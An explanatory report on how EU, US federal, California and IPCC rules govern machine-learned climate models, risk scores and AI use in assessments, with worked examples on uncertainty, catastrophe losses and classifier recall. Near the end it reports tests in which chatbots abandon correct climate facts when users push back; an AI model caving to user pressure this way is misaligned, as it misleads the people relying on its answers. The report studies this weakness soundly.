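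The EU AI Act's research exemption is less secure for a climate model that a national weather service also uses to advise paying clients, because research is then no longer the model's only purpose. The Act's high-risk duties would still not apply, because Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, has no entry for climate projections. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a model of weather patterns as an example of one too narrow to count as general-purpose.

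A tool that helps run a power or water network is harder to classify. Annex III covers AI used as a "safety component" in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples.

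| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for drinking water | Yes |
| Predictor of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Detector of unusual grid data, used in decisions about load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detector of unusual grid data, which a human operator then checks | No |
| Forecast of energy demand | No |
| Forecast of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |

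The two detectors could be the same software, and an operator who checks a warning may well be deciding about load or shutdown. The last example is also hard to reconcile with the amended Act, which counts a component if its failure endangers health and safety. The Commission accepts that a bad imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and interrupt supply, but finds no direct link to harm. A machine-learned wind forecast that feeds into either of the last two tools would presumably also fall outside the high-risk class.

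If the tool is high-risk, Article 13 requires that the utility running it receive instructions. Article 86 expressly excludes critical infrastructure, so residents who lose their electricity get nothing comparable.

The flood-risk score that an insurer uses to price home insurance is outside the high-risk class. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing only for life and health insurance, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that home insurance is not included. The guidelines also exclude tools that a bank uses only to value a house as collateral. If the bank used the flood score in assessing whether the borrower can repay, however, the system that made this assessment would be high-risk. The owner's right to an explanation can therefore depend on which company uses the score and for what purpose.

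EU data protection law may help the owner where the AI Act does not. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about a woman in Austria. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

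The court ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Whether this right applies to a flood score depends on whether the score uses personal data and whether a person takes part in the decision.

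### Does the Act require explainable AI in climate science?

Papers on explainable AI often cite the Act as a reason for their work. Higgs and colleagues write that its transparency duties for high-risk systems encourage the use of explanation methods, though their reference to the Act is dated 2023, before it became law. Huang and colleagues say more broadly that opaque models are a major concern for regulators.

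The EU AI Act arguably encourages explanation methods, since a supplier of a high-risk system might find one useful for meeting Article 13, but it requires them in almost no climate science. Research models are exempt, climate projections are not on the high-risk list, and even the listed systems need no particular explanation method. The Act gives climate scientists a reason to care about explanation mainly when someone builds their models into another product, such as a reservoir controller.

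### Gold Standard Science in the United States

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on 23 May 2025. The order does not mention machine learning, but it covers data, models and assessments in the earth sciences, among other fields. It binds federal employees and, as far as practicable, contractors.

The disclosure rule applies to information that an agency expects to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. If an agency based a building standard on an emulator's projections of coastal flooding, it would have to publish the data, the analysis and the model, including source code where applicable.

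A neural network's source code describes how the network is arranged and trained, but it is less useful than the trained weights, which contain the learned behaviour. Nobody could repeat the projection without the weights. The order doesn't mention them, though its word "models" presumably includes them.

The rule also covers only information in the agency's possession, and policies that protect confidential business information still apply. An agency that bought finished flood projections from a company might have no model to publish. Officials cannot withhold a model merely because it is part of their internal deliberations, unless the agency head approves in writing after notifying the White House science office. But the order gives the public no right that could be enforced in court.

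Agencies must also document uncertainty, including how it propagates through their models. This matters for emulators. If the errors are independent, the total uncertainty is

total = √(parent model's uncertainty² + emulator's uncertainty²)

If the parent model's estimate of warming is uncertain by 0.5°C and the emulator reproduces the parent to within 0.1°C, the total uncertainty is √(0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.51°C. An agency that reported only the emulator's 0.1°C would greatly overstate its certainty, and the order would give critics grounds to object.

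### What the order means for climate evidence

The order singles out one climate scenario, RCP 8.5, in which greenhouse gases and other human influences add 8.5 watts per square metre of heating by 2100. It calls this a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, such as burning more coal than the world can recover. Agencies must now be open about how likely their scenarios are, and should rely on highly unlikely ones only when these are required by law or otherwise relevant to the agency's action.

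Many climate scientists agree that RCP 8.5 is a poor forecast and that researchers too often presented it as business as usual. An unlikely scenario can still be useful for testing how a dam or a model behaves under stress. It can also improve machine learning. For example, including unrealistic CO2 levels in the training data improved the emulator ACE2S-SHiELD+. The order restricts what agencies rely on in their decisions, so it should not prevent such training, but a cautious official might read it more strictly.

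The dispute moved beyond scenarios in July 2025, when the Department of Energy published a review by five researchers known for questioning mainstream climate assessments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the review when it proposed repealing the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. More than 85 scientists argued in a joint critique that the review misrepresented the research. The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, relying mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act.

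Machine learning played no significant part in that episode, but the episode shows why scientists worry about who applies the standards. The department had assembled the five researchers without a public process, and critics argued that the group's report did not meet the order's requirement for unbiased peer review.

Supporters of the order believe the public should be able to check the evidence behind a regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents the order as a way to rebuild trust. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute calls it "a sea-change in national policy". The order's best example is a fisheries ruling in which an agency adopted a worst-case projection for right whales that it thought was very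 likely wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the ruling.

Scientists have objected less to openness than to the order's stated reasons and enforcement. *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of scientific societies, disputes the order's claim that trust is collapsing, citing survey results in which confidence in scientists was below its pre-pandemic level but had begun to recover. *When Certainty Becomes a Weapon*, from the newsletter cehnetwork, warns that the transparency rules could undermine public health science. Health studies often rely on patient records that researchers cannot publish, a problem that climate models mostly don't have.

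The most serious objection concerns who decides whether a scientist has broken the rules. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee, usually a political one, to run the process. This person can have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline, but does not have to consult scientists when setting up the process. Thousands of researchers signed an open letter from the group Stand Up for Science arguing that this would let officials reject inconvenient findings in the name of rigour.

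The order tells agencies to protect dissenting views, and elected governments have always appointed the people who run agencies. Still, every climate projection is uncertain, so an appointee who wanted to reject one could always find an uncertainty that its authors had not fully documented. Machine-learned projections would be especially easy to reject this way, because their behaviour in a warmer climate is hard to test.

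### AI that federal agencies use

Separate rules cover AI systems that federal agencies use themselves. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. These include effects on people's rights, their access to services such as housing or insurance, their health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

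Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train their operators and keep people accountable for the results. They must also offer human review or an appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. The memorandum gave them a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

An emulator that supplies one figure in a climate report would probably not be high-impact, because no decision rests mainly on its output. A system that controlled water releases from a federal dam would almost certainly be high-impact. A machine-learned model could also qualify if it largely determined the lines on federal flood maps, which help determine who must buy flood insurance. The agency would then have to test the model and give residents some means of appeal, but the minimum practices include no general duty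 to trace how the model produced a particular line.

### California and the private wildfire model

Private companies sell climate-risk scores for individual buildings, often without revealing the whole model. Such a score can affect a sale even if no regulator has examined it. In late 2025 the property website Zillow stopped displaying scores from the company First Street on its listings after a large California listing service questioned the scores' accuracy.

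California's insurance regulator had to decide how much insurers must disclose about the catastrophe models they use. State law requires insurers to get approval for home insurance rates, and for years they had to estimate future wildfire losses from at least 20 years of past losses. Insurers complained that this understated the risk, and some stopped selling new policies. A regulation approved in December 2024 lets them use catastrophe models if they commit to covering more homes in high-risk areas.

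A catastrophe model simulates many thousands of possible fires and adds up the expected damage:

average annual loss = sum over all simulated fires of (yearly chance × damage)

If one model estimates that a $400,000 house has a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year, the average annual loss is $2,000. A model that puts the chance at 1 in 100 doubles the loss to $4,000. Local experience can't show which model is right, because the house would probably survive 20 years under either, with a 90 per cent chance under the first and an 82 per cent chance under the second. The regulator therefore has to examine the model itself or test it on many houses.

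The regulation created a review that can happen before any insurer applies to use a model. The model's developer submits it to the Department of Insurance, whose specialists examine it and decide what information insurers must include in later rate applications. Consumer groups can take part, but they must sign a nondisclosure agreement to see confidential material. In the summer of 2025, the department completed its first reviews of wildfire models, from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company.

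The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objects that this keeps the models secret from the people who pay the premiums. It cites Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure behind the state's insurance rules, which lets the public inspect the information insurers file. Developers reply that competitors could copy work that took years. The nondisclosure agreement lets outside experts look for errors, but they can't publish the confidential details others would need to check their conclusions.

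An earlier California regulation, from 2022, covers the risk scores that insurers assign to individual properties, including scores that use machine learning on aerial images. It allows much less secrecy, because the public can inspect any models and data that an insurer files under it, even if the developer claims they are trade secrets.

The 2022 regulation also gives homeowners more rights than the AI Act gives homeowners in the EU. The insurer must tell them their score, where it falls in the range of possible scores, why the property received it, which improvements would lower it, and how much each would save. The improvements might be a fire-resistant roof or a strip of bare ground around the walls. Homeowners can appeal the score, and the insurer has 30 days to decide.

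This is the clearest legal requirement for an explanation in any of these rules, and it requires information people can act on. But an insurer's stated reason could still misrepresent how its model produced the score. If dense brush usually grows on steep slopes, the insurer might cite the slope when the model relied mostly on the brush, and a homeowner who could have cleared the brush would do nothing. Requiring insurers to name the savings from each improvement reduces this danger, because anyone with access to the model can change the input for that improvement and see whether the score falls.

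### Comparing the demands

| Rule | Public disclosure | Documentation | Human oversight | Account of an output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Limited | For users and authorities | Required | Only where applicable |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | None | None | Reasons for the affected person |
| Executive Order 14303 | Data, models and code, with exceptions | Uncertainty and assumptions | No specific duty for AI | None |
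| Memorandum M-25-21 | Entry in a list of AI uses | Tests and impact assessment | Required | No general duty |
| California, risk scores | Filed material, including trade secrets | For the regulator | Appeal to the insurer | Reasons and possible improvements |
| California, catastrophe models | Partial, with confidential review | For the regulator | Expert review of the model | None |

Regulators and scientists disagree most clearly over scenarios. The executive order asks agencies to be open about how likely a scenario is. Many scientists who design emission scenarios avoid assigning probabilities because emissions depend on political decisions that haven't been made yet, sometimes including the decision the scenario is meant to inform. They would rather tell officials what follows from each choice. But the administration has a point that readers will assume a probability if nobody gives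 one, as many did with RCP 8.5.

These rules seldom require the evidence that scientists want. None of the EU or US federal rules described here specifically requires testing a model in a warmer climate, although such tests showed that some AI climate models wrongly simulated cooling over land. Article 13 comes closest because it requires suppliers to describe foreseeable circumstances that would affect accuracy, but it doesn't apply to climate projections.

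Tests on real fires could ease the conflict over trade secrets. California could give each developer the weather and the list of buildings for fires that the developer had not used to build its model, then publish how well each model predicted which buildings burned. Developers would have to reveal their predictions but not their code.

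## What does the IPCC require when AI is used in its assessments?

The IPCC follows procedures that its 195 member governments agree on, so EU and US rules affect it mainly through the tools its authors can get. AI enters its reports in two ways. The studies it assesses may depend on machine learning, as the estimate of the ocean's carbon uptake does, and its authors may use AI themselves to find, translate or summarise studies. The procedures cover the first case only in general terms, and one report has detailed guidance for the second.

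### Machine learning inside the studies

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as already widespread in that research. This background paper briefed participants in two workshops in February 2026. The IPCC has not endorsed it, although Jim Skea chairs the IPCC.

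Under the IPCC's procedures, authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists. Outside experts then review the first full draft of the report, and experts and governments review the second. The authors have to accept each comment or explain why they don't, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies once governments have accepted the report. A reviewer could therefore ask whether anyone had tested a neural network in a warmer climate, and the authors would have to answer, but no rule requires reviewers to ask this.

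Authors also attach confidence levels to their findings, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far the studies agree. Evidence is generally more robust when it comes from several independent lines, so agreement among AI climate models trained on the same reanalysis should add little confidence.

During its sixth assessment, the IPCC adopted the FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other systems) and reusable. Before then, anyone who wanted the data behind a key result had to contact the authors. IPCC TG-Data's *TG-Data Recommendations for AR7* (2023) goes further for the seventh assessment report (AR7), which is now in preparation. It recommends that authors archive the data behind every figure, publish the code they write for the report along with the files needed to run it, and cite other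 people's software by version. Those files would presumably include a neural network's trained weights.

The Panel has not endorsed these recommendations. The advice on publishing code covers only code that authors write for the report, not the code behind the studies they cite, which numbered about 60,000 in the sixth assessment.

None of these requirements is specific to machine learning, so a rainfall projection from a learned model must meet the same ones as a projection from a physics-based model. This is fair, but general requirements can miss faults particular to machine learning. For example, an author who has never trained a network may not think to check whether it used carbon dioxide levels to infer the year. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, says that authors may need guidance on judging AI methods in published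 work, including their assumptions and biases.

### What authors may do with AI

The IPCC has more specific rules for authors' own use of AI, at least in the Special Report on Climate Change and Cities, the first product of the current assessment cycle. The working groups' co-chairs and support staff have given the report's authors a guidance note, which Skea and colleagues summarise. Authors are fully responsible for the text they deliver. They should not use AI to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. They may use it for tasks such as searching for literature, translating and organising datasets, if they document its use and check the results.

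A table in the note sorts common uses of AI, from brainstorming to writing code, into permitted, use with caution, and prohibited. Each chapter's authors must report their use of AI on a declaration form, and support staff check everything submitted for AI use and plagiarism.

This guidance would not have allowed the review of Atlantic currents that was written with help from Google DeepMind's Gemini, though it would have allowed using a model to help find the papers. The UN Environment Programme also barred generated text from its latest *Global Environment Outlook*, but was stricter in requiring experts to get its approval before using generative AI at all.

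Some tasks are hard to classify. Figure creation and code generation are separate categories in the table, yet a script that draws a figure belongs to both. A search tool that ranks 3,000 papers also influences the conclusions if the authors have time to read only the first 300.

The check for AI-written text will probably flag some paragraphs that people wrote themselves. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human-written paragraphs, a report with 5,000 such paragraphs would have 50 false alarms. A flag can justify asking an author for earlier drafts, but it is weak evidence of a breach.

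### What governments have decided

The guidance covers one report. Skea and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that, in the rest of the IPCC's work, author teams and their support staff chose their own methods within the general procedures. They listed whether IPCC-wide standards are needed as an open question.

The February workshop on methods of assessment was meant to help answer this question. According to the IPCC, its tasks included identifying precautions or limits that new methods, including AI, might need. The University of Reading hosted it alongside a workshop on Indigenous, local and practitioners' knowledge, and reports that the two workshops produced recommendations for the IPCC, researchers and funders. The co-chairs of the cities report planned to adopt the recommendations on methods as far as possible. Such recommendations do not bind the Panel. The IPCC (2026) released the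 report on the knowledge workshop in June with a warning not to infer that the Panel or any working group has approved its conclusions.

Governments discussed AI in Bangkok in March 2026, as one of 12 topics for a review of the IPCC's procedures. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) records that Kenya, Belgium, India and Brazil called for guidelines. Russia said authors should not use AI as an authoritative source, while Iraq supported introducing it because it could save a lot of time. These positions are compatible, since a guideline could allow authors to search with AI but forbid them to cite its answers as evidence. But governments could not agree on how to run the review, and the Panel postponed it to future sessions.

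New rules on AI may not need a formal amendment. The IPCC's legal officer told governments that changes in practice or guidance could deal with each of the 12 topics, although an amendment would be a better way to handle conflicts of interest. But Buck and colleagues point out that a comprehensive AI policy would need consensus in a plenary session.

Governments have struggled to reach consensus on much simpler matters. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when to publish the main AR7 reports. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four proposed timetables, with completion dates between April 2028 and July 2029. The resumed session in early December dealt only with the work plan and the budget. Governments agreed on the 2027 budget but postponed the timetable again, according to Carbon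 Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

Meanwhile, work on the main reports has started. The authors held their first joint meeting in December 2025, and the IPCC had selected all of them by March 2026.

### What AI supposedly cannot do

Skea and colleagues list seven things that AI cannot do and attribute these limits to how the systems are built, which incremental improvements will not change. Some of the limits concern ability, which tests can measure and which has improved quickly. Others concern who should be responsible for a judgement, which does not depend on how good the models are.

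| AI cannot ... | Reason given | How the claim stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assign confidence or likelihood ratings | Ratings combine evidence, physical understanding and unpublished expert knowledge | Models can propose ratings, but the authors have to answer for them |
| Ensure its own transparency or auditability | Nobody can fully explain why a model calls a paper relevant | Still true, but outsiders can measure how often it is right |
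| Understand situations beyond its training data | It matches patterns and cannot reason about anything new | Wrong as a general claim, since AI systems now prove mathematical results that nobody had proved before |
| Work without human direction | It cannot set the questions or notice that a whole approach is flawed | Weaker than it was, since agents now plan and revise long tasks, but governments still decide what a report covers |

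Some evidence supports the claim about confidence ratings. Skea and colleagues cite research in which general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident and specialised ones struggled with the reasoning behind the IPCC's ratings. Newer models than those tested may do better.

The IPCC could test this by removing the confidence levels from a set of findings, asking a model to restore them, and comparing its answers with the originals. Unpublished AR7 drafts would make a better test than published reports, because the model's training data may include the published answers, but the IPCC would need to run the model on its own computers. Accuracy alone could also be misleading. If authors had rated 60 per cent of the findings "high confidence", a model that always answered "high" would score 60 per cent without assessing anything.

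Even a model that passed could not simply replace the authors, because a confidence level records what named experts concluded after arguing about the evidence, and they have to defend it to reviewers and governments. The authors could still use a model's rating to challenge their own. If the model rated a finding "low" and they rated it "high", they could check whether they had overlooked a study.

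The claim about auditability is correct, but it applies to people as well as AI. No system can certify itself, and neither can a human reader, who may not be able to say exactly why one abstract seemed relevant and another didn't. Skea and colleagues conclude that experts must be able to verify, question and overrule the output. Experts can do much of this for a program that sorts literature without knowing how the program works.

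### Auditing a literature classifier

The need for such programs is growing. The volume of climate literature doubles roughly every five to six years, according to Skea and colleagues. Al Khourdajie cites an estimate that the studies cited in IPCC reports amounted to 60 per cent of the indexed climate literature at the first assessment and about 15 per cent at the sixth. IPCC authors leave out many papers for good reasons, such as poor quality, but they can also miss important ones because there is so much to read.

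A classifier learns from abstracts that experts have labelled. In a variant called active learning, the program repeatedly chooses which papers the experts label next and learns from those labels. This finds relevant papers quickly, but the labelled papers are not a random sample, so experts cannot use them to estimate how many relevant papers remain unread.

The audit therefore needs a fresh random sample. The most important quantity to estimate is recall, the share of relevant papers that the classifier accepts.

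Suppose a search returns 50,000 records, a scale Skea and colleagues mention for this kind of screening. The other numbers here are invented. The classifier accepts 8,000 records and rejects 42,000. Experts then read random samples from both piles without knowing which one each abstract came from.

| Pile | Records | Sample read | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant papers in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
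| Accepted | 8,000 | 400 | 320 (80%) | 6,400 |
| Rejected | 42,000 | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 840 |

The classifier has missed about 840 relevant papers, because the rejected pile is large and about 2 per cent of it is relevant. The estimated recall is therefore 6,400 ÷ (6,400 + 840), or about 88 per cent. If recall were only 71 per cent, as it may have been for the map of climate impact studies by Callaghan's team, the classifier would have missed about 2,100 relevant papers.

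The share of correct decisions would not show how many relevant records this classifier misses. Most records are irrelevant, so a program that rejected everything would be right about 86 per cent of the time. This classifier is right about 95 per cent of the time, and an author team that saw only that figure might assume that little was missing.

The estimate of 840 is also uncertain, because it depends on only 20 papers in the sample. With 95 per cent confidence, the share of relevant papers in the rejected pile is between about 1.2 and 3.1 per cent. The classifier could therefore have missed between 500 and 1,300 papers, and its recall could be between 83 and 93 per cent. To halve that range, the experts would have to read about 4,000 rejected abstracts instead of 1,000.

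Authors can miss fewer papers by making the classifier less strict. Most classifiers score each paper and accept those above a threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raised the number of accepted papers from 8,000 to 12,000, and the number of relevant papers among them by 550 to 6,950. Recall would be 96 per cent and only 290 relevant papers would be missing, but the authors would have 4,000 more papers to check. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the question. Missing the fortieth study of heat and wheat yields matters little, but missing the only study of a particular island could change a finding.

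An average can also hide a bias. Suppose 6,800 of the 7,240 relevant papers are in English and 440 are in other languages.

| Language | Relevant papers | Accepted | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6,800 | 6,120 | 680 | 90% |
| Other | 440 | 280 | 160 | 64% |
| All | 7,240 | 6,400 | 840 | 88% |

The classifier misses more than a third of the relevant papers in other languages, but this barely lowers its overall recall. A random sample of 1,000 rejected papers would contain only about four of those 160 papers, so auditors would need a separate, larger sample of non-English records to notice the problem. Skea and colleagues ask how the IPCC can stop AI from further marginalising this literature. Measuring recall by language would be a practical first step.

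An audit is valid only for the version of the classifier the auditors tested. If the supplier updates the model, its decisions may change, so the team would need to keep a frozen copy or repeat the audit. Two experts should label each sampled abstract, since they may disagree about its relevance. Skea and colleagues also worry about deliberate manipulation, which an audit could miss if someone had written a few abstracts specifically to get past the classifier.

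Such checks are not yet routine. Skea and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, which found a lack of rigorous evaluations of AI tools for reviewing evidence. Human searches should be tested in the same way. Unless someone measures what share of relevant papers the authors' usual searches miss, nobody can say whether a classifier that misses 12 per cent is better or worse.

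### Two roles and four futures

Al Khourdajie distinguishes two possible roles for the IPCC. As a producer, it would run AI tools itself, for example to screen papers or map which topics they cover. It would need written rules for choosing, testing and documenting these tools, and would not let them write the synthesis. As an assessor, it would judge AI-made maps and reviews published by other researchers, as it judges any other study. He considers the roles complementary and wants experts to make the final judgements in both.

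The assessor role fits the IPCC's existing mandate better, because it does not require the IPCC to develop anything. But authors would depend on the maps other people chose to make, and would need the skill to spot a bad one. The producer role would give authors more control and would include an audit like the one above. Both roles could widen inequalities among authors, since computing power and training are easier to get in rich countries.

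Al Khourdajie also worked with Holly Jean Buck, Shinichiro Asayama and Oliver Geden, a vice-chair of an IPCC working group, on *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck et al., 2025). The paper uses thought experiments, not forecasts, to consider how society's attitude to AI could limit the IPCC's choices. They published an expanded version in 2026.

| | People largely trust AI | People largely resist AI |
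|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the work | **Rise of the agents:** AI agents search the literature and update drafts, and authors become checkers | **Public backlash:** any use of AI damages the report's reputation, and author teams split over it |
| People direct the work | **Superior truth machine:** outsiders publish rival AI-written assessments that readers may prefer | **Anticipatory resistance:** authors avoid useful tools and struggle with the volume of papers |

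The situation in late 2026 has elements of several scenarios. Agents can already do much of the work described in the first scenario, while the guidance for the cities report is closer to anticipatory resistance. The rival assessments described in the third scenario could become a problem even if the IPCC bans AI completely, because anyone with a capable model can use it to assess the same literature.

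Buck and colleagues argue that a more accurate summary would not necessarily serve the IPCC better. Hundreds of researchers reach a shared view by arguing over the evidence, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments seldom dispute it later in climate negotiations because they have already agreed to it. A machine-written summary might be as accurate but have less authority.

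This is a good reason to keep people in charge of conclusions and summaries, but a much weaker reason to make them screen 50,000 abstracts by hand, because screening doesn't give any government a stake in the result. The guidance for the cities report gets the division of work between people and AI roughly right, although it relies on authors to check what the tools find.

A strict ban could also look like another barrier for authors from developing countries, because AI translation and language help could reduce the disadvantage that non-native English speakers face. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which these speakers needed 91 per cent more time to read papers and 51 per cent more time to write them.

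They expect the IPCC to settle somewhere between banning AI and requiring it, and suggest that it develop criteria for comparing AI-assisted assessments with traditional ones. They warn that if the IPCC does not prepare, author teams may end up using whatever commercial tools are available. Al Khourdajie thinks many scientists are probably already using such tools.

### Chatbots that explain the reports

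The sixth assessment is about 8,000 pages long, and some readers already ask chatbots about it instead of reading it. The IPCC cannot control most of those chatbots. Buck and colleagues discuss whether the IPCC should offer an official chatbot, license approved tools, or supply developers with a curated set of its findings and their confidence levels.

Al Khourdajie is mainly concerned that chatbots drop the confidence language. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and a paraphrase that turns "will likely increase" into "will increase" removes that information. One remedy is retrieval, used by the chatbot ChatClimate, in which the program finds relevant passages in the report and bases its answer on them. Retrieval reduces invented facts, but the model can still misinterpret the passage. Developers can also make a model give the same answer every time, but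 Buck and colleagues note that it may then repeat the same mistake.

Al Khourdajie thinks some of these faults are inherent because language models don't genuinely reason. That explanation looks dated after the past year's progress, but the faults are easy to test for. A developer could ask a chatbot about 500 IPCC findings and count how often its answers preserve the IPCC's confidence level.

A chatbot that answers correctly at first may also change its answer when a user disagrees. In November 2026, UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and University College London reported tests of how often models abandoned correct climate facts under pressure. The tests covered up to 33 models and 13 languages. A high score on ordinary questions could hide this weakness. For example, if a chatbot answered 95 per cent of questions correctly but abandoned one correct answer in five when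 the user insisted it was wrong, only 76 per cent of users who pushed back would end up with the correct answer.

Testing in many languages matters because the IPCC translates only parts of its reports, mainly the summaries, into official UN languages other than English. Translations from the sixth assessment were still incomplete in February 2026. Readers who don't know English therefore have the most reason to ask a chatbot, even though they are the least able to check its answer against the full report.
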